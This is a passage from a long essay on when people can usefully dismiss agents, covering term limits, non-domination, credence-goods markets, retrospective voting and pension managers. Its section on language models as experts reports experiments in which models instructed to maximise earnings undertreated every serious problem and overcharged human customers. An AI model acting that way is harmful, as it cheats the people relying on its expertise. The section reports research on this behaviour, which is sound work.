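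A discretionary right also lets people keep an agent they have come to trust and, if the law allows it, remove an agent between scheduled departures, for example after a visible disaster. In his 2024 article, Przeworski calls both term limits and recall "palliatives". He argues that they may restore some confidence, but people will still have to live under laws they dislike. A term limit also lasts only as long as those in power respect it. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office.

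### Keeping the right until it can be used well

A principal who can't evaluate an agent today may be able to do so later, when results arrive or someone invents a better test. Suppose the agents in the earlier model, half of them good and half bad, work for ten years. A good agent's work is worth 1 per year, and a bad agent's is worth 0. The principal learns nothing for five years and then gets a perfect test.

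A principal with no right to replace the agent can expect 5 over the ten years. One with the right keeps the agent for the first five years, for an expected 2.5, and then replaces a bad agent with a new one picked at random. This raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.75 a year, which adds 3.75 over the second five years and brings the total to 6.25. The right is therefore worth 1.25 from the first day, even though the principal could only use it at random for the first five years.

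If the chance that such a test ever arrives is only 40%, the right is worth 0.5, and a principal who gave it up for a discount worth 0.2 would be making a mistake. This may be the strongest reason for a lone client to insist on being able to leave, since it applies even if the client knows nothing yet and can't threaten the adviser.

Przeworski makes a similar argument about governments under the name "precaution". If a competent government weakens elections, its supporters must choose between keeping policies they like and keeping their full ability to remove the government later. Many people seem willing to give up some of that ability. In the interview, Przeworski recalls research by Milan Svolik and Matthew Graham suggesting that only about 6% of Americans would refuse to tolerate any violation of democratic rules, whatever they got in return. He adds that other research finds people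 strongly against giving up democracy altogether.

The value of waiting disappears if the harm is irreversible. Suppose a bad agent does so much damage in the first five years that no successor can produce anything afterwards. The principal can then expect 5 with or without the right, because the test comes too late to help. A retirement saver who discovers at 65 that her adviser's plan was bad may be in nearly this position, since a better adviser cannot give her back the years in which she could have saved.

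The right's value also shrinks if agents can block their own removal. In the example, the whole gain comes from replacing bad agents, who have the most reason to resist. If they succeed 80% of the time, the right is worth 0.25 instead of 1.25.

In the interview, Przeworski describes how this can happen in politics. When a government starts to threaten democracy, opponents who take to the streets can look undemocratic themselves, because the government has just won an election. If they wait, the government may become too strong to remove, as in his examples of Venezuela and Turkey. But governments that had eroded democracy still lost elections in Poland and Hungary.

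A principal who can't judge performance could instead dismiss any agent who tries to block removal. A cancelled election or a large new exit fee is much easier to recognise than a bad economic policy or investment plan. But some attempts are harder to spot. Przeworski describes how Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. Both presented this as extending democratic rights, but Przeworski thinks both were obviously after votes. Erdoğan gained reliable voters in Germany, while Berlusconi's change backfired. A voter who wanted to punish only attempts at entrenchment would have struggled to decide whether these changes counted.

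### Standing

Someone may also want the right to replace an agent because of the position that right gives them. Popper objected even to a benevolent dictator, because such a ruler would take away other people's responsibility for their own affairs. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this kind of objection into a theory of non-domination, which means not living under someone else's uncontrolled power. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, since the master could stop being kind at any time.

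Pettit (2019) argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state's power over its citizens is justified only if the state does not impose an independent will on them, however good its results and however able and virtuous its officials. This condition looks promising for principals who can't evaluate their agents, because it is separate from the results and ability they have trouble judging.

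But Pettit asks for more than a right to dismiss. He thinks citizens must share equally in imposing a "controlling discipline" on what the state does. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) requires each citizen to have a share of influence that has an effect and does not depend on anyone's goodwill. This influence must also push the government in a direction that people find acceptable.

A coin toss fails this test because citizens have no influence on the result. Elections in which voters know nothing about the government's conduct do somewhat better. Everyone has a share in the decision, the result binds the government whether or not it is willing, and the votes decide who holds office. But these elections don't push policy in any particular direction, since a government that serves the voters is no more likely to stay in office than one that ignores them. Pettit's theory therefore supports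 the idea that the right must not depend on the agent's permission. But it undermines the claim that holding the right is enough to prevent domination, because people who can change their rulers but never affect how they are ruled are still under someone else's control.

A power to dismiss seems to give people some standing, even if it falls short of Pettit's ideal of non-domination. No ruler can treat the office as personal property if the people can remove whoever holds it. Pettit also wants citizens to be able to challenge laws in the courts, in the media and through protest. That may suit people who cannot assess a whole government, because they may still know that one law is harming them.

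The right does more for a client's standing than for a voter's. Pettit observes that, in a sense, a state does not impose its monopoly power on resident foreigners, because they are formally free to leave. Voters who dismiss a government immediately get another with much the same powers over them, while a client who dismisses her adviser can hire someone else or nobody. She may be unable to tell whether the next adviser is any better, but she doesn't have to put up with one who bullies her or ignores her instructions. She has this protection only if she has an acceptable alternative. A patient who needs urgent surgery in a town with one surgeon is formally free to refuse, but in practice she is in the surgeon's power.

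## Markets where customers can leave but cannot tell good service from bad

A client can dismiss an adviser who bullies her, but the threat of dismissal improves the advice only if advisers expect to lose clients by giving bad advice. Economists have studied this problem most closely in markets for expert services such as repairs and medical treatment, where customers can usually go elsewhere but often don't know what they needed or what they got.

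Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as retirement advice, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheap one would have been enough, and someone who buys organic food can't tell from the taste how the farmer grew it.

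Being able to leave protects customers well against a bad winemaker, because they can tell the wine is bad when they drink it. But a mechanic who sells unnecessary repairs may keep many satisfied customers, because they don't know the repairs were unnecessary.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

An expert can do too little work to solve the problem (undertreatment), do more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or bill for work that nobody did (overcharging). Customers often notice undertreatment eventually because the problem remains, as when a car still won't start after a repair. Overtreatment and overcharging are harder to notice because the problem goes away.

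Some evidence suggests that customers who can judge the work get different treatment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Overtreatment may not explain the whole gap, since doctors might be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

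Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that two rules, liability and verifiability, address different abuses. Suppose half of broken cars need a major repair, which costs the garage 6, and the other half need a minor one, which costs 2. The major repair fixes any car, but the minor repair fixes only minor faults. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. The garage posts prices of 8 for a major repair and 4 for a minor one, and owners don't yet know what is wrong with their cars when they decide whether to hand them over.

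With no rules, a selfish garage does the minor repair on every car and charges 8, for a profit of 6. The owner pays 8 for a 50% chance of a working car, which means an expected loss of 3. Owners who foresee this stay away.

Under liability, the garage must fix the problem, so it can no longer undertreat. It now does the major repair on cars that need it and earns 2. On the other cars it does the minor repair, charges 8 and earns 6. An unnecessary major repair would earn it only 2, so it has no reason to overtreat, but it still overcharges. Owners pay 8 for a working car and gain 2.

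Under verifiability, the owner can check which repair the garage did, for example by asking for the old part, but not whether the car needed it. The garage can therefore no longer overcharge by billing 8 for a minor repair. The other two abuses depend on the prices. At 4 and 8, the garage earns 2 on either repair, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. If it charged 6 for the minor repair, it would earn more on that one and do it on every car. Charging 10 for the major repair instead would lead it to do a major repair on every car. In theory, customers work this out from the price list and buy only from garages that earn the same on both repairs.

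### Why leaving is not enough

Suppose there are no rules and a car owner leaves a garage with her car still not fixed. The next garage can profit as much from cheating her as the last one did. She can leave again, but she has no way to find a garage with a different incentive.

Competition does lower the price. Suppose a working car is worth 10 to its owner, and owners who don't go to a garage get 1.6, perhaps by taking the bus. They will accept a price of 3 even if they expect the garage to cheat, because a 50% chance of a working car is worth 5, which leaves them with 2. The garage earns 1, so together they gain 3. Honest repairs would produce 6 on average, because the right repair costs an average of 4. But an honest garage would have to charge more than 4 on average to make a profit, and it couldn't prove to new customers that its repairs were worth the extra money.

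Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that markets can keep experts honest by themselves, but only if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, there must be either liability or verifiability, and it must be so much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair that customers are in effect committed once they have a diagnosis. The last condition is a problem for anyone who relies on the right to leave, because in this model customers keep experts honest by choosing carefully beforehand and then staying. In some other models, customers who can easily take a diagnosis elsewhere spend too much on searching and repeated diagnoses.

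Customers may still benefit from having more sellers if they can partly observe quality. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, models a market with fixed prices in which buyers get a noisy signal of each seller's quality. In the best outcome for buyers, they choose the seller with the best signal, as long as that signal is good enough. More sellers then bring higher quality or make buyers more willing to buy, because a seller who offers poor quality is less likely to look best among many rivals. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are.

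### Testing the right to leave in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these ideas on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds, with the same costs and values as in the garage example, but sellers set their own prices. After each round, customers learned their earnings, so they knew whether the treatment had worked. If it had, they still didn't know which treatment they had needed.

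The experiment had 16 versions. Sellers faced liability, verifiability, both or neither. Customers either chose among the four sellers or were assigned one at random, whom they could refuse. In some versions, they could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Customers who could both choose and recognise sellers came closest to a full right to replace an agent, since they could remember who had failed them and go to someone else.

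The table shows each market's efficiency, which is the share of possible gains from trade it achieved. A market where everyone stayed out would score zero.

| Customers could | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither choose nor recognise sellers | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| recognise sellers | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| choose sellers | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
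| choose and recognise sellers | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

When neither rule applied, the right to replace a seller had no statistically significant effect on efficiency or undertreatment. Sellers undertreated 64% of customers with serious problems when customers could recognise and choose sellers, and 53% when customers could do neither. Customers with this right earned an average of 0.94 a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

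In the versions without liability, choice or recognition, customers bought again 57% of the time after a successful treatment, but only 32% of the time after a seller had undertreated them. However, half the customers in any round had a minor problem, which every treatment solved, so they could not find out that the same seller would have cheated them on a serious one.

Some sellers were honest without any threat. In the version with no rules, no choice and no recognition, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Good treatment in a market like this may therefore result from the expert's decency rather than the customer's freedom to leave.

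Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which correspond to a market where every customer has a serious problem. Customers in such a market always find out if they were cheated, so the service is an experience good. There, sellers behaved much better when customers could recognise them, and better still when customers could also choose among them. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that recognition helped less in their market because some cheating went undetected. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if leaving works only against failures that customers can see.

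Contrary to the theory, verifiability had no effect on its own. Only about 4% of price lists gave sellers equal profits on both treatments, and even then sellers overtreated 40% of the customers with minor problems. But verifiability helped customers who could both choose and recognise sellers. Efficiency rose to 46%, and undertreatment was 36%, compared with 60% among customers who could do neither. Overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%, which cancelled part of the gain. Customers may have gone back to sellers who had visibly given them the expensive treatment. If so, verifiability made the right to leave partly usable by giving customers something to act on.

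Liability prevented sellers from undertreating customers, even those who could neither choose nor recognise sellers. Efficiency reached 84% for this group, although sellers still overcharged them 75% of the time when they had the chance. When customers could choose and recognise sellers, the average price fell from about 7.8 to 5.2, and customers' earnings more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.7 a round. Customers can compare prices without knowing anything about repairs, so once liability had taken care of quality, they could use their freedom to leave to get a better deal.

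### Computer repair and dentistry

In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had test customers take computers with a planted fault to repair shops in Austria. The customers told some shops that an insurance company would pay. Those shops charged over 80% more than the others, which charged about €70 on average, mainly by replacing more parts than necessary and billing for too much working time.

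All these customers were free to go elsewhere, and their computers had the same fault. In a survey, repair shops attributed the higher bills mostly to insured customers caring less about the cost. This suggests that a customer who watches the price is partly protected because shops fear losing her, even if she knows nothing about computers, and that this protection disappears when somebody else pays.

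In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with free capacity did so more often, which suggests that some of the wrong recommendations were motivated by money rather than honest mistakes. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. Because the researchers could not assign competitors to dentists at random, this is only weak evidence that having more alternatives doesn't help patients.

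The patient's apparent knowledge did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations either. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), a later field experiment on repairs by Kerschbamer and colleagues similarly found that customers did no better when they could diagnose the problem themselves, but that online ratings helped. Ratings pool the experience of many customers, some of whom may have had problems that exposed a bad repairer.

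The experts in both the computer and the dental study were dealing with new customers. They might treat a regular customer better, because they have more future business to lose, or worse, because she has stopped comparing prices.

### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei put Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet into markets based on the 2011 experiment. Four experts offered their services to four customers, who each made a single choice. In some markets, the model played the experts and people played the customers. In others, the model played both roles or, for comparison, people did.

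When the model played both customers and experts, no customer went to an expert unless liability applied, in which case every customer did. These customers assumed that experts would cheat. They were right about experts instructed to maximise their own earnings or given no goal, but wrong about most of those instructed to be fair or to maximise everyone's total earnings.

Human customers were more trusting, but this did not always benefit them. Without any rules, 66% went to an expert when the experts were human, and 44% to 50% did when the expert was the model. The model, instructed to earn as much as possible, undertreated every customer with a serious problem. The market reached 61% of its maximum total earnings with human experts and 37% with the model in its basic version. These figures are not comparable with those from 2011 because they include what customers earned by staying out.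 After adjusting for the mix of problems, Erlei found that a group of four customers earned about 4.5 less with the model than with human experts, while the experts earned about 1.2 more.

The liability rule protected the quality of the service and raised efficiency to 84% with either kind of expert, but it didn't give customers a fair share of the gains. The model always charged the higher of its two prices, so experts using it earned about 6.6 more than human experts, and customers earned about 3.3 less.

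Customers who judge experts by their incentives can still be badly served. Erlei gave one version of the model data from earlier markets between people. Under verifiability, it then charged 4 and 8, prices at which it earned the same from either treatment and had nothing to gain by cheating. About two-thirds of customers went to it, the same share as with human experts, but it undertreated everyone with a serious problem. The customers had reasoned in line with economic theory, but that theory is based on the assumption that experts with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest.

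Telling customers the model's goal helped them much more. In another experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to the model and choose its goal: their own earnings, fairness, everyone's total earnings, or no stated goal. Most experts used the model. Without rules, the share of customers choosing a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11% when Erlei disclosed the goals, and the share choosing a model that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency rose from 52% to 74%, and customers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9, while experts' earnings barely changed.

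Disclosure had a different effect when every model was self-interested. The share of customers using any expert fell from 70% to 56%, while the share going to a human expert rose from a fifth to more than half. Customers could not judge the model's work, but they used what they knew about its goal to avoid the model.

These disclosures were always true, and the experts didn't know that customers might see their choice. Erlei points out that in a real market, every expert would want to claim good intentions, and the claims would soon be worthless unless a regulator enforced them. The experts also had a reason to hide their goals. When customers could not see those goals, experts with self-interested models earned 1.9 on average, more than experts in any other version without rules.

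### What changes when customers come back

Customers in Erlei's markets could choose an expert or stay away, but they could never return to an honest expert or leave one who cheated them. The results therefore provide evidence about how customers choose an agent, but very little about how they remove one. An expert who would cheat a one-time customer might behave well if doing so could keep that customer for years.

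In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran 16-round markets in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all the experts and customers. Few customers bought from self-interested experts at first, but prices fell quickly and nearly all customers were buying by the fourth round.

Self-interested experts undertreated virtually every serious problem, even when customers could recognise individual experts and go to a competitor. Experts with no stated goal undertreated about 87% of serious problems when customers could recognise them and nearly all when customers couldn't. Customers mostly followed the lowest prices, so experts lost business for being expensive rather than for cheating. Typically, about three customers chose the same expert.

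Being able to recognise experts even seemed to make customers worse off. With self-interested experts, the four customers together earned $55 over 16 rounds if they could recognise experts and $160 if they couldn't. The four would have earned about $102 by never buying anything. Erlei and Meub conclude that the customers failed to use their knowledge to discipline the experts.

Luck probably explains most of this difference, however. Experts charged about 4 and undertreated in both versions. The reported prices and earnings imply that about 69% of purchases solved the customer's problem when customers couldn't recognise experts, but only about 48% did when they could. When experts always give the cheap treatment, that share depends on how many customers happen to have minor problems. With experts who had no stated goal, the difference in customers' earnings was reversed. So the experiment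 shows that fraud persisted through 16 rounds in which customers were free to leave, but it doesn't show that recognising an agent is harmful.

Changing the experts' goals had a far larger effect than letting customers recognise the experts. Experts told to be fair or to maximise total earnings undertreated fewer than 7% of serious problems in the markets without rules. But those told to maximise total earnings set prices so low that they lost money, which no real business could keep doing.

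It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Human customers in the 2011 experiment spread their business across more sellers and reacted strongly to bad treatment. Newer language models may also be better at noticing when an expert cheats them. Sixteen rounds is also a short relationship, and because the end is known, a selfish expert in theory has no reason to protect a reputation that will be worthless after the last round.

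### Making the right usable or replacing it

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the market for AI services. Users can see how fast and cheap an AI system is, but they may not find out how often it is wrong even after using it. The paper models two companies that each choose between a low-quality system and a better one that makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. A company with the better system can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it.

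Suppose two companies compete for 100 users. A better system would be worth 5 more to each user, and offering and certifying it would cost a company 200 more in total. Users will pay the extra 5 only if they understand the certificate. If 50 users understand it, a company can collect an extra 250 and will offer the better system. If only 30 do, it can collect just 150, so neither company will offer the better system, even though it would still be worth 500 more to users as a whole. *AI as a Credence Good* calls this outcome a quality trap, because both companies offer the inferior system although users and companies together would gain if one of them offered the better one. Users may be free to switch companies, but they would get an equally bad system.

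The model includes three remedies. Standardised certificates make the right to replace usable, much as disclosed goals did in Erlei's experiment, because they help more users recognise quality, so companies that offer it can win their business. Minimum standards ban the worst systems whether or not users would have left them. Liability makes errors more expensive for companies, which gives them a reason to improve quality even if no users would leave.

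Minimum standards and liability therefore partly replace the right, because customers no longer have to detect bad service and leave to get something better. The laboratory evidence favours this approach, since liability without the right to choose achieved about twice the efficiency of verifiability with it. But customers under liability still need the right, because sellers who cannot cheat on quality can still charge too much. Customers who could leave got much lower prices.

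Liability was also unrealistically strong in the laboratory, because sellers could not choose a treatment that would fail. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may not be able to tell whether a patient is still in pain, and that results often depend partly on what the customer does. An expert who is unsure of the diagnosis may also choose an unnecessarily expensive treatment to avoid being sued.

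Liability works only if somebody can recognise the failure and trace it to the expert. A driver whose car breaks down on the way home from the garage knows that something is wrong and has a fair chance of proving that the garage caused it. A saver with a bad retirement plan may be unable to tell that the plan is bad or prove that the adviser is at fault. In that case, liability can protect her only if a court or regulator can judge the advice itself, and the right to leave does not protect her because she sees no reason to use it.

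## Whether outcomes alone show whom to remove

Voters usually have more information than a saver with a bad retirement plan. They know whether they have a job and what food costs, and they can compare this with how they lived when the government took office.

Political scientists have used this kind of knowledge to defend uninformed voters. V. O. Key (1966), in *The Responsible Electorate*, argued that voters can rationally reward and punish governments using simple measures such as the state of the economy. Morris Fiorina (1981) developed the idea in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections*. People can feel the results of a policy without knowing what the policy was, just as a passenger can tell the bus is always late without knowing how to plan a timetable.

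On this view, voters want good results and mostly don't mind how a government gets them. The government knows, or can find out, which policies work. If voters remove governments under which life gets worse, every government has a reason to use its knowledge for the voters' benefit, and it hardly matters that voters lack that knowledge. Voters will make mistakes, but in a large electorate many of these cancel out unless people tend to be wrong in the same direction.

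The argument can fail because voters misjudge how things went, or because things went well or badly for reasons that had little to do with the government.

### Adding up a record

Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, tested whether people can judge a record when almost nothing interferes. Each participant received 16 payments from an imaginary official called an allocator, then chose whether to keep that allocator for another 16 payments or draw a new one at random. Participants exchanged the payments for real money, so they had a reason to choose well.

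Allocators' average payments ranged from 950 tokens a round for the worst to 1,450 for the best. Each allocator's payments varied around that allocator's average with a standard deviation of 400, so a generous allocator could easily have a few bad rounds. A new allocator would pay 1,200 on average. The best rule was therefore to keep an allocator who had averaged more than 1,200 and replace one who had averaged less.

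Sixteen payments were enough for this rule to work well. If every type of allocator between 950 and 1,450 was equally likely, the variance between allocators was 500² / 12, or about 20,800. The variance due to luck in a 16-round average was 400² / 16, or 10,000. So about 68% of the variation in the averages participants saw came from the allocators themselves, and the average was on the same side of 1,200 as the allocator's type about 84% of the time.

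Participants kept about 80% of the allocators who had paid more than 1,200 and about 60% of those who had paid less. They responded to performance, but still kept most of the allocators they should have replaced. If they made mistakes as often with records far from 1,200 as with records near it, being able to replace allocators gained them only about 11 tokens a round, compared with 53 under the best rule. Mistakes were probably rarer when records were far from 1,200, so participants may have gained somewhat more.

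An agent would have little to fear from such a principal. A good record raised an allocator's chance of staying by only 20 percentage points, which was too little to make an agent behave well in the earlier incentive model.

Huber and colleagues also found three biases. Participants who learned about the choice only late in the game gave too much weight to the most recent payments. A lottery that changed participants' earnings but had nothing to do with the allocator affected whether they kept the allocator. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent payments also made participants weigh those payments more heavily. These biases appeared even though the researchers had told participants that every payment mattered equally.

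Favouring recent results wastes a lot of information. Someone who looked only at the last four payments would place an allocator on the right side of 1,200 about 72% of the time. With only the last payment, they would be right 62% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

Later experiments are more favourable. In *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews asked participants to manage a factory, watch a worker's output for 16 weeks, and then either extend the worker's contract or hire someone else. They ran 11 experiments, each with 248 to 1,376 participants, and paid bonuses according to output. Participants rewarded and punished workers in line with their productivity, although nobody gave them a summary or told them what counted as good. Hart and Matthews conclude that people often make sensible use of the information they come across.

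The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same kind of behaviour, since people who keep 80% of good agents and 60% of bad ones are also responding to productivity. The factory may also have made the task easier to understand. Hart and Matthews left out political parties because they wanted to test theories of how people add up a record, and they accept that party loyalty would probably change people's responses. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well voters judge than to an estimate of how well they judge in an election.

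### Sharks and football

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters often punish incumbents for bad times whether or not the incumbents are to blame. They call this blind retrospection. Their most famous example is from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey and holidaymakers stayed away from the coast. In that November's election, President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in four beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels would have expected from the rest of the state.

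In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) studied all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. An attack in a county was associated with an average loss of 0.5 percentage points for the president's party, which they could not distinguish from no effect. Of the ten versions of the analysis they tried, six showed a loss and four showed a gain, and all ten ruled out an average loss of more than 2.2 points.

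Fowler and Hall also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases without a shark attack. They found a gap as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these cases and a statistically significant gap in 27%. Votes on the coast often shift differently from votes inland, for many reasons.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks usually sway elections. In 1916 the resorts had 75% vacancy rates in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Most shark attacks cause no such losses, and nobody blames the president for them. Fowler and Hall had also questioned their decision to exclude Essex County from the analysis. Achen and Bartels defended it on the grounds that the Democratic boss there had worked against Wilson in 1912, so the 1912 vote was a poor guide to the vote Wilson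 should have expected in 1916.

The point about Essex is persuasive but makes little difference, because including the county slightly increases the estimated effect of the sharks and makes the estimate less precise. The comparisons without sharks are a bigger problem. Achen and Bartels object, correctly, that these comparisons only show that many things influence elections. But if gaps like this appear without sharks in more than a quarter of cases, it is hard to be confident that sharks caused this one. Researchers are still arguing about the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?*, published in February 2026, returns to the 1916 election and its effects on tourism.

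Football would be an even clearer test, because no president or governor decides who wins a game. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that the party in office did better when the local college football team had won in the ten days before the election. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes suspected that this was a coincidence, and describe their tests in JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*. A real effect should have been stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent was running again. Professional football should also have had a similar effect, but none of these predictions held.

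Healy's co-authors, with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, then added newer data. The estimated effects weakened but mostly kept the same direction, and the researchers took this as broad support for the original finding. Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the combined data came from the original study, so a coincidence there would still affect the combined result. In the new data alone, most of the estimates went in the opposite direction from the original finding.

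In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues agree that the evidence is weaker than it once seemed, but think their critics overstate this, partly by misclassifying which years count as new. Fowler and Montagnes reply that the plan Graham and colleagues wrote before their study counted the disputed elections, from 1980 to 1984, as old data. The original finding was probably a coincidence.

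Achen and Bartels's argument would be only slightly weaker if both examples were wrong. They accept that few irrelevant events sway elections, but they think those that do affect a substantial share of elections, mainly through the economy. Their evidence includes droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and voting during the Great Depression. The drought results may also be too strong, since Fowler and Montagnes report that the newer analyses cast doubt on earlier findings about droughts, floods and tornadoes. Still, a recession that begins abroad can affect voters everywhere, and it is much harder to judge the government's responsibility for a recession than for a football score.

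Mistaking luck for skill harms voters' selection of governments more than it harms governments' incentives. Voters keep some bad governments and remove some good ones. But if bad luck lowers every government's chance of re-election by ten percentage points, however hard it works, a government still gains as much from working hard as it did before.

### What a disaster can reveal

Voters can punish a government after a flood without believing it caused the flood. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside politicians' control change what voters can learn about those politicians.

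Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that their mayor is competent and a 50% chance that her challenger is. When there is no flood, competent and incompetent mayors get the same results, so voters learn nothing and re-elect her. In a flood, a competent mayor organises a good response 80% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. After a bad response, the voters' estimate for the mayor falls from 60% to 33%, so they remove her. This happens in 36% of floods, so a flood cuts her chance of re-election from 100% to 64%, even though voters don't blame her for the flood itself.

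A flood can also save a mayor's job. If voters had started with only a 40% estimate for her, they would have removed her without a flood. With a flood, she has a 56% chance of responding well, and a good response would raise their estimate to 57% and keep her in office. So a finding that disasters help or hurt incumbents does not by itself show that voters are irrational.

Studies have found that disasters can both hurt and help incumbents. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?* reviews earlier research, including data from 156 countries over 35 years in which disasters made governments more likely to lose power. In India, governing coalitions lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote when rainfall was one standard deviation away from the ideal level. But *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) studied American mayoral elections between 1989 and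 2021 and found that a disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the incumbent's share of the vote by more than 6 percentage points.

Earlier disasters had no such effect on the mayors' vote. This is harder to explain as voters learning about a mayor's ability, since they could learn almost as much from her handling of a flood two years ago as from her handling of one last month. Taheri Hosseinkhani suggests that people rally around their leaders in a crisis and soon stop thinking about it, much as the participants in the allocator experiment favoured recent payments. Turnout also fell by 1.4 points, so part of the mayors' gain might come from changes in who voted.

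An average over all disasters can't show whether voters distinguish disasters that officials handled well from those they handled badly, which is the comparison that matters for accountability. Research on relief is more encouraging, because several studies find that voters reward politicians who deliver it or who quickly declare an emergency. However, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness. People who receive relief know they need it, but when preparation works, voters see only a storm that did little damage and may not realise that the government helped limit it.

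### Knowing whom to blame

Stephanopoulos gathered evidence that most American voters cannot name a bill their representative in Congress supported or opposed in the past few years, and that only about half know which party has a majority in Congress. Fewer know which party controls their state legislature.

Large numbers of Americans are wrong about results as well as legislation, including growth, unemployment and the budget deficit. This weakens a reply open to Key and Fiorina, that voters can judge results without knowing about legislation. Voters' judgments also depend heavily on party. Democrats and Republicans both tend to approve of the record of a president from their own party, even when it is poor. People may know their own wages and expenses much better than these national figures, but their own finances are a less reliable guide to how the government has done.

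Party loyalty also affects how voters assign responsibility. They tend to credit their own party when times are good and blame the other when times are bad. Many people hold the president responsible for natural disasters and for deadlock in Congress. State legislative elections follow national trends almost perfectly. A state legislator can therefore lose her seat despite doing well, or keep it despite neglecting her work, because of how voters feel about the president.

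This evidence comes from the United States, and it leaves some room for voters to judge better. Stephanopoulos notes that voters hold the president more responsible for an agency when the media report that the president has more control over it. He also finds that voters know more, and judge incumbents more by their records, when elections are close. In an experiment that Taheri Hosseinkhani cites, people relied less on party when they learned what each official's duties were. Part of the difficulty is that voters lack simple facts about who does what, which somebody could supply.

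Even when voters assign blame correctly, they may not get better results. In *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected*, Marinova studied 18 developed democracies over 30 years. Unemployment was no lower after elections in which voters punished governments for a bad economy than after elections in which they failed to assign blame.

Marinova's example is Britain in 2010. The number of unemployed people had risen from 1.44 million to 2.47 million in five years, and Labour lost about 90 seats and left government. Unemployment then stayed at or above its 2010 level for three of the next four years before falling to 1.97 million. These figures can't show how Labour would have done had it stayed in office.

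Marinova's study was preliminary and looked only at unemployment, which also depends on the world economy. Its results seem to conflict with the benefits of turnover that Marx and colleagues found in close elections, and close elections give better evidence of cause and effect. But both findings can be true, because a new government may do better overall without doing anything about the particular problem that brought it to power.

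### Professional principals with exact figures

Pension funds and endowments have fewer of these problems. They employ professional staff, often take advice from consultants, and know exactly how each investment manager's returns compared with the market's. If outcomes alone show whom to remove, these principals should be able to identify the right managers.

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 plan sponsors between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but those managers did not beat it after they were hired. Dismissed managers usually went on to earn about the same returns as the market, and sometimes better. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have done no worse by keeping the one they dismissed.

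In theory, a patient principal should eventually learn from outcomes whom to remove, as voters do in the model of Kartik and colleagues when incentives are weak, but this can take a very long time.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 2% a year on average, and luck moves each year's result up or down with a standard deviation of 6%. After *n* years, the average result has a standard error of 6 / √*n*. A common test for whether a result is more than luck is that it should be at least two standard errors from zero, so

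2 ≥ 2 × 6 / √*n*,

which requires *n* to be at least 36. The manager would probably have retired before her record could show with reasonable confidence that she was any good.

Institutions usually can't wait that long. After three years, the standard error is about 3.5%, and a manager with this much skill has a 28% chance of having done worse than the market. A manager with no skill has the same chance of having beaten it by 2% a year or more. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will have beaten the market by nearly 7% a year over three years, so anyone who hires the manager with the best recent record is probably hiring one of the luckiest.

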